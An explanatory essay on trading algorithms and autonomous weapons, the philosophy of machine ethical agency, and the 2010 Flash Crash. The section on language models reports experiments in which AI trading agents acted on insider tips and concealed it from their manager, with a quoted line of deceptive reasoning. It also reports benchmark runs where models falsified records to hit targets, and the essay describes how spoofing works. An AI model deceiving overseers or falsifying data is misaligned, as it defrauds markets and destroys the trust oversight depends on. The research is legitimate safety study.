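# Trading algorithms and military robots: machine decisions that harm people, and who is responsible for them

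## What trading programs and military machines decide today

A trading algorithm is a program that decides whether, when, at what price or in what quantity to place orders in a financial market, with little or no human action for each order. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many other machines in finance and war make only part of such a decision and leave the rest to a person. A machine "decides", in this sense, when more than one outcome is possible and its output settles which one occurs, whether or not it has a mind. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, regulators and diplomats have argued over who should be held responsible when people lose money or are killed as a result.

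On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a group of American mutual funds set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The funds used a program that, according to the official findings reproduced in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the volume that the market had traded over the previous minute. The program calculated how many contracts to sell, and nobody had to approve the number. Its target would be 900 after a minute in which 10,000 contracts changed hands, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 did.

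On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard (UK Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The battery's computer classified radar tracks by their flight profile and by whether they answered an electronic identification signal. The Tornado was descending towards the battery and gave no answer, so the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched.

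### Order books, market makers and execution algorithms

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy or sell at given prices and quantities. Suppose the highest bidder for a stock will pay $9.99 each for 500 shares, the next will pay $9.98 each for 800, and the lowest asking price is $10.01. The two-cent gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread, and the quantity waiting at each price is the depth of the book. Someone who must immediately sell 1,000 shares gets $9.99 each for the first 500 and $9.98 each for the rest. If the book had less depth, the same sale would push the price down further, so anyone with a large amount to sell cares how fast they sell it.

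A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices, a cent or two at a time, on a very large number of trades. Everyone else's trading costs depend on that spread. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (2010), Gensler, then head of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, said that market-making firms tend to design their own algorithms, which get orders into the exchange in microseconds. A market maker risks losing money when it trades with someone who knows more. Firms that predict prices well run less of that risk, so they can quote a narrower spread and stay in the market at times when human traders might have stepped back, as the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, observed in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026).

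The mutual funds' sell program was an execution algorithm, which split a large order that a person had decided on into many small ones. Gensler described how little an investor has to do to start one. The investor uses a drop-down menu to choose the period for the trade, the largest share of total volume it may make up and the portion of the order that other traders can see, then clicks "OK". Capping the share of volume is based on the assumption that a busy market can absorb more selling. This is usually true, but on 6 May 2010 volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, the AFM's report on its 2022 investigation, distinguishes execution algorithms, which carry out an investment decision made elsewhere, from other trading algorithms, which also make the decision.

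### Written rules, learned predictions and learned actions

A person wrote the rule that tied the selling to volume, but much trading software now relies on relationships that a program has learned from data. In supervised learning, a program receives many past examples with the right answers and adjusts the weight of each input until its own answers come close. A firm might train a program to predict the price one second ahead from the volume waiting in the order book and the recent price trend. The prediction then becomes one of several inputs to an otherwise ordinary trading program. The AFM found that this causes confusion in conversations with firms, because such a firm may deny that it uses machine learning in its trading, on the grounds that the learned part never sends an order.

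Designers give a self-learning algorithm a set of permitted moves and a reward, such as profit, and it finds by trial and error which move earns the most reward in each situation. This method is called reinforcement learning. The AFM gives the example of a market-making program that has to choose where in the order book to place an order. In the past, when the book looked as it does now, a buy order at the fifth-best price contributed most to profitable runs, so the program places one there. The designers chose the reward, not the price, and someone who wants to know why the program chose that price may find little evidence beyond the record of what earned the most reward.

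An agent built on a large language model takes a goal in ordinary words, plans steps towards it and operates other software to carry them out. In principle, one could research a share, decide to buy it, place the order and later revise the plan with no person involved. Language models can also play a much smaller part. FMSB, an industry body that sets standards for wholesale markets, gives an illustrative case in *AI in Trading* (2026). A language model turns news and analysts' reports into a score for market mood, but the firm keeps the model several steps away from any order because it is too slow.

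### From air-defence guns to drones

Military machines also differ in how much of the decision they make. The oldest group defends ships, bases and troops against missiles and aircraft. An incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds, so systems such as the Patriot and the US Navy's Phalanx gun have an automatic mode. Once the crew switches it on, the machine fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone stops it. In other modes the machine classifies the target and a person launches, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. The word "autonomous" has long caused confusion in this field. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the Patriot crew were operating "autonomously", meaning that the battery had only a radio relay to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still in transit.

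A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a missile. It flies over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target and explodes. An operator assigns and supervises each mission of Russia's Lancet, and the munition steers itself in the final dive. Other models carry software that can detect targets as well as follow them.

Small attack drones have gained a narrower ability called terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone by video link, which jamming often breaks in the last stretch before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target, and software on the drone keeps it in view and steers the rest of the way. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, "Jack", a drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, used the term "task-level autonomy" for this kind of function, as well as for automatic tracking and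 assisted navigation.

Decision-support systems propose targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the US military's working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is too narrow, because it covers the device that does the damage but not the software that selects targets and directs force. This argument has some merit, since the choice of whom a missile will hit may be made long before launch. But the wider definition could include a good deal of ordinary staff work, and it would blur the difference between a machine that proposes an attack and one that carries it out.

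### In, on and out of the loop

People who work on these machines describe the supervisor's position in relation to a loop, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot act until that person approves the particular action. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* if none of them can step in, because nobody is watching, the communication link has failed or the action is over too quickly.

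Whether a person is in the loop depends on the decision, and one machine may make several. A drone pilot who marks a vehicle is in the loop for the choice of target, but is out of it for every decision the drone makes after the link drops.

| Machine | What a person decides | What the machine decides | The person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | Total amount, period, share of volume | Size and moment of each order | On the loop |
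| Market-making algorithm | Strategy and risk limits | Each price and quantity | On the loop |
| Air-defence missile that the crew launches | Whether to fire | What the radar track is | In the loop |
| Air-defence missile in automatic mode | When to switch the mode on | What the track is and whether to fire | On the loop |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The target | The path of the last stretch | In the loop for the target, often out of it afterwards |
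| Loitering munition that selects its own target | The area and the kind of target | Which object to hit, and when | On the loop, or out of it without a link |
| Decision-support system | Whether to accept a proposal | Which targets to propose | In the loop |

The term "on the loop" covers the widest range of cases. For example, a trader who supervises a fast market-making program can shut it down but cannot read each of its orders.

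### When a decision is ethically significant

Most decisions these machines make are no cause for concern. A decision is ethically significant when it affects people who did not consent to it, either by harming them or by sparing them harm, and another choice was available.

The condition about consent excludes much trading. Two professional firms that bet against each other have both accepted that one of them will lose. A person whose pension fund is buying shares has less clearly accepted a loss. Large orders leave traces, such as steady buying pressure, and the AFM describes how a self-learning algorithm can learn to buy ahead of them, so that the price rises before the fund has finished. The fund pays more, and the saver, who had no say, ends up with slightly less. A trader might reply that this is competition and that quick traders have always profited from slow ones. The AFM worries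 that software could do it so consistently that it distorts trading costs, and the regulator wants further discussion with the industry before deciding how to respond.

A decision is significant whether it harms people or saves them. If the Patriot track had been a real anti-radiation missile, launching would have protected the crew, and the decision would have mattered just as much. A significant decision is not necessarily wrong, since a lawful attack on enemy soldiers is as significant as an unlawful one.

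On whether another choice was open, the RAF's board of inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A program had another choice if it could have produced a different output within the limits its designers set, which does not require free will. If a fixed rule allows only one output for a given input, the choice belonged to whoever wrote or selected the rule.

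A machine can make a decision that harms people without holding any information about that harm. Learning programs use features, which are numbers representing the parts of the world that someone has judged relevant beforehand. The Patriot's computer had data on flight profile and the identification signal. Only the signal could have indicated that there were two people in the cockpit, and the Tornado's signal had failed. The sell program tracked trading volume, which doesn't measure who bears a loss.

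Learning by reward does not make a program consider whom it might harm. Suppose a program is rewarded for selling at good prices. It may discover that placing buy orders and then cancelling them raises the price at which it sells, because other traders mistake the orders for real demand. A person who did this on purpose would be spoofing, a form of market manipulation. The program does not assess whether anyone is misled; in the AFM's phrase, "it merely learns that it works". The philosopher James Moor called a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, an ethical impact agent, and the term fits every machine in the table. Agents built on language models are a slightly different case, since they can at least produce sentences about who might get hurt.

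### What is in use in late 2026

Algorithms do most of the trading in some markets. AFM (2023) put their share of transactions on Dutch capital markets at 74 per cent. Their share of currency trading is harder to measure because so much of that trading takes place directly between customers and dealers. The Bank for International Settlements' *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) reports that 59 per cent of currency trading was electronic in April 2025, but that figure includes trades made by people who click on a dealer's quote, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the algorithmic share.

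Machine learning is widespread in trading software. In *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* (2023), the Dutch regulator, the AFM, reported on four large Dutch firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was used in 80 to 100 per cent of their algorithms for liquid products such as shares and futures. The AFM called machine learning "widespread" in April 2026, but it was still relying on its 2023 study. There is less evidence on self-learning algorithms. The AFM found none in its 2022 sample, though some firms said they might adopt them soon, and it warned that the sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general. In its 2026 analysis, the AFM said that brokers and market makers use self-learning models, but it did not say how many.

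FMSB gives the most detailed recent account of where trading systems use AI. Most often AI is a small module within a larger system, and it forecasts volumes or recommends a trading venue. Separate controls cap the price and size of orders before they reach the market. As far as FMSB understands, generative AI does not trade directly anywhere. FMSB also writes that no trading system runs with full autonomy, by which it means without any supervision, but a supervised system can still send many orders in a row that no person has seen. FMSB's account calls for some caution because its members are the firms that use these systems.

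The AFM judged in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread", and pointed out that brokers and exchange controls stand between any agent and the market. On 20 November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders also consider it distant, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have jobs to protect, but the regulator, which has no such interest, came to much the same view. Investment managers are still automating more of their trade execution. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, published on 24 November, Lyudvig (2026) interviewed Alex Voitenok of the asset manager Acadian about AI-driven execution that works alongside human oversight.

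Evidence about weapons is poorer, because much of it comes from armies at war and their suppliers. Terminal guidance is certainly in use. Ukraine has put it in the interceptor drones it sends against Russian jet drones, according to The Strategist. The largest recent figure concerns the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military intelligence, on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes's own reference work credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", but this describes the weapon's capabilities and doesn't show how often a person had already chosen the target.

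Other observers have denied that autonomous weapons are in use in Ukraine. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, CSIS found autonomy "not yet present on the battlefield". It noted that Ukraine's military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, so many announcements overstate how autonomous the systems are. Ukraine's unmanned systems completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites CSIS as saying that none of the systems there finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. The CSIS study predates the Hornet campaign. It also uses the US military's definition of autonomy, which requires a system to cope with complex and unpredictable surroundings. A munition that picks out a vehicle on an empty road might not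 meet that definition but still count as an autonomous weapon system.

According to one report, Ukrainian forces tested drones around the middle of 2024 that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed. A developer who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability but were not yet using it widely. This seems the most likely reading of the evidence. Software that steers a weapon to a target chosen by a person is in daily use. Software that chooses the target itself also exists and may sometimes have done so, but no public source establishes how often. Russia is moving in the same direction in small steps, according to CSIS in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Software that selects targets and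 directs forces from behind the front is further along, and CSIS considers it fielded in both armies.

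## Four kinds of ethical agent, and where these machines fall

In 2006, Moor proposed four kinds of ethical agent, the weakest of which is the "ethical impact agent." The term fits a Patriot missile battery and a wristwatch equally well, so it doesn't distinguish machines with safeguards from machines without them. The other three kinds depend on what designers have put into a machine and on what the machine does with ethical information.

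### Moor's classification

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) illustrates the ethical impact agent with a computerised watch that helps its owner be on time for appointments. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar are a more serious case, since they reduce the need for slave boys to ride the camels, though nothing in the robots refers to the boys.

An impact agent can become harmful even if the machine doesn't change. Moor's example is the "Goodman agent", a program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It is named after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, known for a puzzle about properties that seem to switch at a set date. The program worked until the end of the 1990s, but then it treated the year 00 as earlier than 99, so a payment due in January 2000 would have looked long overdue. The mutual funds' sell program of May 2010 had a similar weakness,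 because its volume rule was safe only while a busy market could absorb the selling.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually to do with safety or security. A cash machine must pay out the right amount and check that the account holds enough money, and it often limits daily withdrawals. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground or another plane is too close. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue. He also allows for built-in vice, as in the spam zombie, a personal computer that a virus has configured to send junk email to many people.

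An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant facts in many different situations, use them to decide what to do, and find a resolution when principles conflict. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) describes such a machine as acting from ethics, "not merely according to ethics". A cash machine acts only according to honesty, because it pays what the bank owes but would pay the wrong amount if it were programmed to.

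A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts and purposes that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human. In 2009 Moor still considered sophisticated explicit agents science fiction, and he doubted that full ones would arrive in the foreseeable future, if ever. The roboticist Alan Winfield points out in *How ethical is your ethical robot* that the gaps between the kinds are unequal, with a small step from impact agents to implicit ones, a much bigger one to explicit agents, and a "huge gulf" before full agents. Moor accepted that one machine can belong to several kinds, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

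### Price limits, kill switches and no-fire sectors

The 2010 sell program had a volume target and no price limit, so it was only an ethical impact agent. If the funds had prevented it from selling more than 3 per cent below the morning's price and added a kill switch that let a trader cancel every outstanding order, it would have been an implicit ethical agent. The kill switch counts as a safeguard even though a person has to press it, because Moor also counts cockpit alarms, which leave the action to the pilot.

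The program would not have understood why the floor mattered, because it only compares two numbers. Stopping at the floor protects other investors if the price fell because the program's own selling used up the buyers. But if the price fell because a war broke out and the shares really are worth less, stopping leaves the funds' savers holding an investment that may keep falling. The program stops in both cases, and it has no data to distinguish them.

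A trading algorithm's code does not show why it has a price floor. A firm may set one purely to protect its own returns, while an exchange may require the same floor to keep the market orderly. It is doubtful that the firm's design includes any ethical consideration. The daily cap on Moor's cash machine is ambiguous in the same way, since it protects customers from thieves and the bank from losses. Whether a machine is an implicit ethical agent therefore depends partly on its designers' reasons.

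An air-defence gun can have no-fire sectors, ranges of direction into which it will not shoot even in automatic mode. A crew might block the directions between 40 and 60 degrees because a hospital stands there, but the gun stores only the two angles, not the reason for them. If the hospital moves its wards to a building at 70 degrees, the gun will still fire in that direction at anything that meets its criteria. If a missile heading for the hospital comes in at 50 degrees, the gun will not fire, and the people the limit was supposed to protect may die. A soldier with orders not to fire towards the hospital could see that both situations call for a different response from the gun's.

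In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan treat this lack of adaptability as the mark of an implicit agent, which reacts in fixed ways and cannot adjust to a new ethical situation. Self-learning algorithms are harder to classify. A program written to mislead other traders by placing orders it will cancel is an implicit unethical agent, like the spam zombie. If a program learns the same trick by trial and error, nobody designed it to deceive, but the deception is just as much a part of how it works. Moor's definitions do not settle which kind of agent that program is.

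### A trading model that hides an insider tip

Language models are the hardest machines to classify as implicit or explicit agents, because they can state a rule, apply it to the facts and still break it. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, in an experiment described in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026). GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform at a fictional firm. It then received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. It could trade on the tip, against company policy, or leave the shares alone, and if it traded it had to report the trade to its manager. It had no instruction to lie. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided disclosing it. How likely it was to trade depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly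 discouraging such trades.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (*When Agents Collude*, 2026) reran the scenario in October 2026 on seven older models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They ran each model 100 times on every combination of four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", and five kinds of pressure.

| | One agent | Team of three agents |
|---|---|---|
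| Traded on the tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
| Concealed the tip in the report, having traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept concealing it when the manager asked directly | 96.5% | 99.8% |

In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the last made the decision. Teamwork mainly made the trade more likely; once agents had traded, they usually concealed it in both set-ups. Instructions to behave ethically generally helped, but they did little for teams under what the experimenters called existential pressure. Those teams still kept up the deception in 80 per cent of runs. Another language model classified the results, so some runs may be misclassified.

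In one run, Llama 3.1 70B noted in its private reasoning that it had acted on "improper information" and wrote, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response." It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted the shares' potential from market trends. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to decide what to do. Llama's reasoning included the relevant consideration, but Llama used it there to shape the cover story rather than to decide whether to trade. Moor described unethical versions of impact agents and implicit agents, and a model that behaves like this may be an unethical explicit agent. Human fraudsters can be similar, since their careful lies usually suggest that they know the rules.

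The same run raises a problem for the test Moor preferred. He proposed judging a robot's ethical competence chiefly by the justifications it offers, because people disagree too much about the right answers for a simple comparison of decisions to work. Llama's explanation to its manager was fluent and plausible but false, so an examiner who read only that reply would not have learned why the model bought the shares.

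### Whether the model was deceiving anyone

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper, questions whether the experiment shows deception, because the model is in effect instructed to play a trading bot with an elaborate persona. The objection matters to anyone who wants to know what a model would do outside a role, but it matters less to a bank. A bank that deployed a model would also give it a role in a prompt, and the orders the model sent in that role would be real.

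Shkolnikov goes further, arguing that chance alone can produce what looks like deception. Suppose a machine tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It will trade and deny it a quarter of the time, though nothing in the machine selects the denial because it misleads. Language models also choose their words partly by chance, so a model may give a false answer even though it gave that answer a lower probability than the truth. Shkolnikov therefore ran two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, through the trading scenario and measured how strongly each favored concealment before it generated an answer.

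Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager had not already heard about it than when the manager had, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The coin-tossing machine would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question, from 8 to 59 points for Gemma and from 1 to 25 for Qwen. An instruction to maximise returns also made concealment more likely, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. The models were therefore not simply pursuing the profit their role called for, although Shkolnikov treats that comparison as exploratory.

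In a last experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models a motive for hiding the tip, and in a further condition also spelled out the tactic. Spelling it out raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown a deceptive goal that belongs to the model itself rather than coming from the prompt or the training data. That is a fair reading, but it matters mostly for whether a model could be a full ethical agent. Moor's definition of an explicit agent does not require a machine to originate its own goals, and he expected programmers or training to supply its ethics.

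Training can change how often models break the rule. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the share of team runs that ended in the forbidden trade fell from 68 to 37 per cent. A second stage, in which a smaller honest model guided each model's answers, reduced persistent deception in teams from 30 to 15 per cent. The general lesson carried over to a case that the training had left out, whereas a price floor works only for the case that someone foresaw. This is closer to what Moor meant by principles that a machine adjusts to fit the situation, but unlike a price floor, the training did not guarantee that the models would follow the rule.

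### What tests of newer models find

The broadest evidence on more capable models comes from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which a 2026 revision extended to 12 models on the market that spring. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, four of them about finance, in which a model working with files and software tools can hit a performance target only by breaking a rule it was given. In one, a clinical trial needed 50 patients a day, but only 30 were eligible. MiniMax M2.7 relabelled the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients as data-entry errors and overwrote them.

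A panel of language models graded every run for deliberate violations. Claude Opus 4.7 committed none in 80 runs. The rate was 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5, 43.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. Newer versions were not reliably safer. Grok's rate had risen from 40.0 per cent in version 4.1, and GPT's from 6.3 per cent in version 5.1. The task also made a difference. Across the models, 66.7 per cent of runs broke the rules when preparing a journal submission, compared with 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant application with much the same statistics.

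Li and colleagues then asked each model to grade its own violations. GPT-5.5 rated 82.4 per cent of them unethical and Grok 4.20 rated 93.9 per cent unethical, which suggests that few of the violations came from ignorance of the rules. But the models may not have made the same judgement while they were working. Shkolnikov's experiments show that asking a model about an earlier choice changes the text it is responding to, and the answer may be made up on the spot. The scenarios are also artificial, and no person checked the grades. Still, the results from 2023 to 2026 consistently indicate that many language models can apply ethical rules to new situations, as an explicit agent must, but that whether they follow those rules varies with the model, the instructions and the setting.

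### Other ways to draw the lines

In their 2008 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classified machines on two scales rather than one: autonomy and sensitivity to values. Operational morality is at the lower end, where designers have anticipated the situations and chosen the responses. A machine with functional morality can itself assess some of what is ethically at stake, and responsible moral agency is the level above that. Having two scales is useful for weapons, which can be high on one and low on the other. An air-defence gun in automatic mode is highly autonomous but almost insensitive to values. Software that flags a school near a proposed target and leaves the decision to an officer has little autonomy but is more sensitive to values.

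In a 2004 article, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without having a mind. On their account, it must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it operates. It must also be able to cause moral good or evil. By these criteria, the 2010 sell program falls short because its rule never changed, while a market-making program that keeps learning as it trades would qualify. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who expects a moral agent to hold some ethical information, since the learning program may hold none.

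Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, keep two of Moor's categories but reject his way of telling them apart. His distinction depends on a machine's internal reasoning, and they consider modern systems too complex and opaque to check that. They also deny that a machine's stated reasons are a good guide, since different ethical theories can recommend the same act and a machine might produce reasons that had no part in causing its behaviour. Instead, they look at what an outside observer can expect of the machine in a given choice.

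Their definitions use three sets of options. Let *P* contain the options that observers consider permissible, *M* the options that the machine's own sorting treats as permissible, and *C* the options that would reveal a defect, because the maker has promised that they will not occur. A machine is implicitly ethical in that choice if:

- everything in *M* is also in *P*;
- everything outside *M* is in *C*;
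- observers see no ethical difference between the options in *M*.

It is explicitly ethical if:

- whenever *M* contains an option, it also contains every option that observers consider ethically equivalent;
- the machine never treats a permissible and an impermissible option as equivalent;
- at least one option lies outside both *P* and *C*, so that the machine could do wrong without being broken.

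No machine can be both implicitly and explicitly ethical in the same choice, because every impermissible act open to an implicitly ethical machine is a malfunction, and at least one open to an explicitly ethical machine is not. A selling program that sells below its price floor has malfunctioned, like a toaster that electrocutes someone. A language model that buys shares on a tip has done wrong without malfunctioning, because no maker has promised that this cannot happen. Whether the model also meets the other two conditions depends on how well it sorts its options. The self-grading results are encouraging but incomplete, because they cover only runs that the judges had already condemned. The same model might be implicitly ethical about the size of its orders, if a separate control caps them, and explicitly ethical about the tip.

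The scheme handles the misbehaving trader better than Moor's does, since it expressly allows an explicit agent to act badly. But it also implies that if engineers could guarantee that a model would never trade on a tip, the model would no longer be an explicit agent in that choice, however well it reasoned. This is odd, because few people would say the same of a human trader whose honesty was beyond doubt.

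Researchers disagree about how to classify even very simple machines. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it has to crash, steers towards the fewest, because it is programmed to maximise total happiness. They count it as a crude explicit agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues consider a machine that merely picks the highest number from a table to be an implicit agent. The two groups would disagree in the same way about a weapon that aimed at the point with the lowest estimate of civilian deaths. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, avoids the dispute by treating agency as a continuum, along which robots move as they acquire new capacities.

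### Whether "agent" is the right word

All these schemes assume that a machine can be some kind of agent. Formosa and Ryan think the word does not fit Moor's lowest category, because a kettle that can burn someone's hand does not act in any meaningful sense. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) reports that Joanna Bryson compares AI to a car or a computer, a tool that may be very complex without being a moral person, and makes the more practical objection that talk of machine agents can shift blame from designers to the algorithm. Brey (2014) takes a middle position, that technological artefacts play important moral roles but only people have moral agency.

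One reply is that being an agent takes less than being a person. *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins 2006) requires, among other things, that a robot be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and that its behaviour make sense only if one ascribes to it some intention to do good or harm. This standard excludes, for example, the 2010 sell program, because its volume rule explains every order it sent. Intention is at least the shortest explanation available for a model that hides a tip from a manager who has not heard of it, and is less inclined to hide it from one who has.

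Moor replies that such language can be a convenience. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he calls it the intentional stance: people predict what a chess program or a word processor will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, without supposing that it has them. He was also clear that this implies little about responsibility. A robot that is not a full ethical agent can be causally responsible for what it does, and the proper response is to repair it. Bryson's warning still matters, because most people take "agent" to mean more than this, and a firm or an army under investigation has every reason not to correct them. Repairing the machine also only prevents the next accident and does nothing for the people who have already lost money or relatives. Whether they can fairly blame anyone is a separate dispute.

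## Market crashes and losses caused by trading programs

Regulators have used exchange records and the firms' own logs to reconstruct several failures of trading programs, in places second by second. The reconstructions show what people decided beforehand, what the programs then did that nobody had chosen, who lost money, and who paid a penalty.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices in New York had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a sell program belonging to the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures. Between 2:41 and 2:45:28 the main share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent, and about fifteen minutes later they had regained nearly all of the loss. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash*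 (2016) that no news explains the fall or the recovery.

People at the fund company had chosen the total and the rate of 9 per cent of volume. They had set no limit on price or time, so nobody had chosen how fast the contracts would sell. The company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using manual orders as well as programs that accounted for price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the same number took about twenty minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the preliminary findings from May and the fuller findings from September of a joint investigation by staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US securities regulator.

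The program sold quickly because it tied its sales to trading volume. When trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program sells five times as much. That is reasonable if the extra volume comes from investors who want the contracts. But if fast trading firms are just passing the same contracts back and forth, the market can absorb no more selling than before.

A simplified calculation shows when this gets out of hand. Suppose that other trading amounts to a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. If *V* is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next minute is

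10,000 + *k* × 0.09 × *V*

If the first buyer keeps the contract (*k* = 1), volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If *k* is 5, volume settles at about 18,200 and the program sells about 1,640. If *k* is 10, volume settles at 100,000 and the program sells 9,000. If *k* is above about 11 (1 divided by 0.09), volume never settles, because each round of selling creates enough trading to trigger a bigger one. The danger of the same setting can therefore change from day to day, depending on how long the intermediaries hold what they buy.

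On 6 May, high-frequency firms held the contracts they bought for very little time. In fourteen seconds shortly before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 E-Mini contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. Each firm's program traded sensibly, since a market maker that has bought more than it wants in a falling market should sell. By 2:45 the sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and few buyers remained.

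At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini contract for five seconds. Prices began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed. The sell program kept selling until about 2:51 as prices rose, but it did no visible harm once buyers had returned.

The stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before the crash. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold at $17 did not. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, cancelled no futures trades. No regulator penalised Waddell & Reed for the sell program.

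### The dispute over the cause, and Navinder Sarao

CME Group said its markets had worked properly that day and noted that no participant had reported a trade as an error. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) accepted the staff's account but took it to show that "there was no one culprit", since traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce when the big sale began.

In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Mini futures alone from London and had paid programmers since late 2008 to automate his spoofing. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how his main program worked. At the click of a mouse, it placed four to six very large sell orders, the nearest usually three or four price steps above the best asking price. When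 the market moved, the program moved all the orders with it in about half a second, so they stayed visible but hardly ever traded. Other traders and their programs reacted to the apparent selling by lowering their prices, and Sarao bought from them. Of 19,888 such orders over several years, only 90 were even partly filled. In one email he asked a programmer to vary the order sizes because otherwise people would notice, "rendering my spoofing pointless".

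On the day of the crash, this program ran for nearly four and a half hours. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), its orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the book. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. The CFTC argued that this imbalance helped drain the market of buyers, and that the lack of buyers led to the crash.

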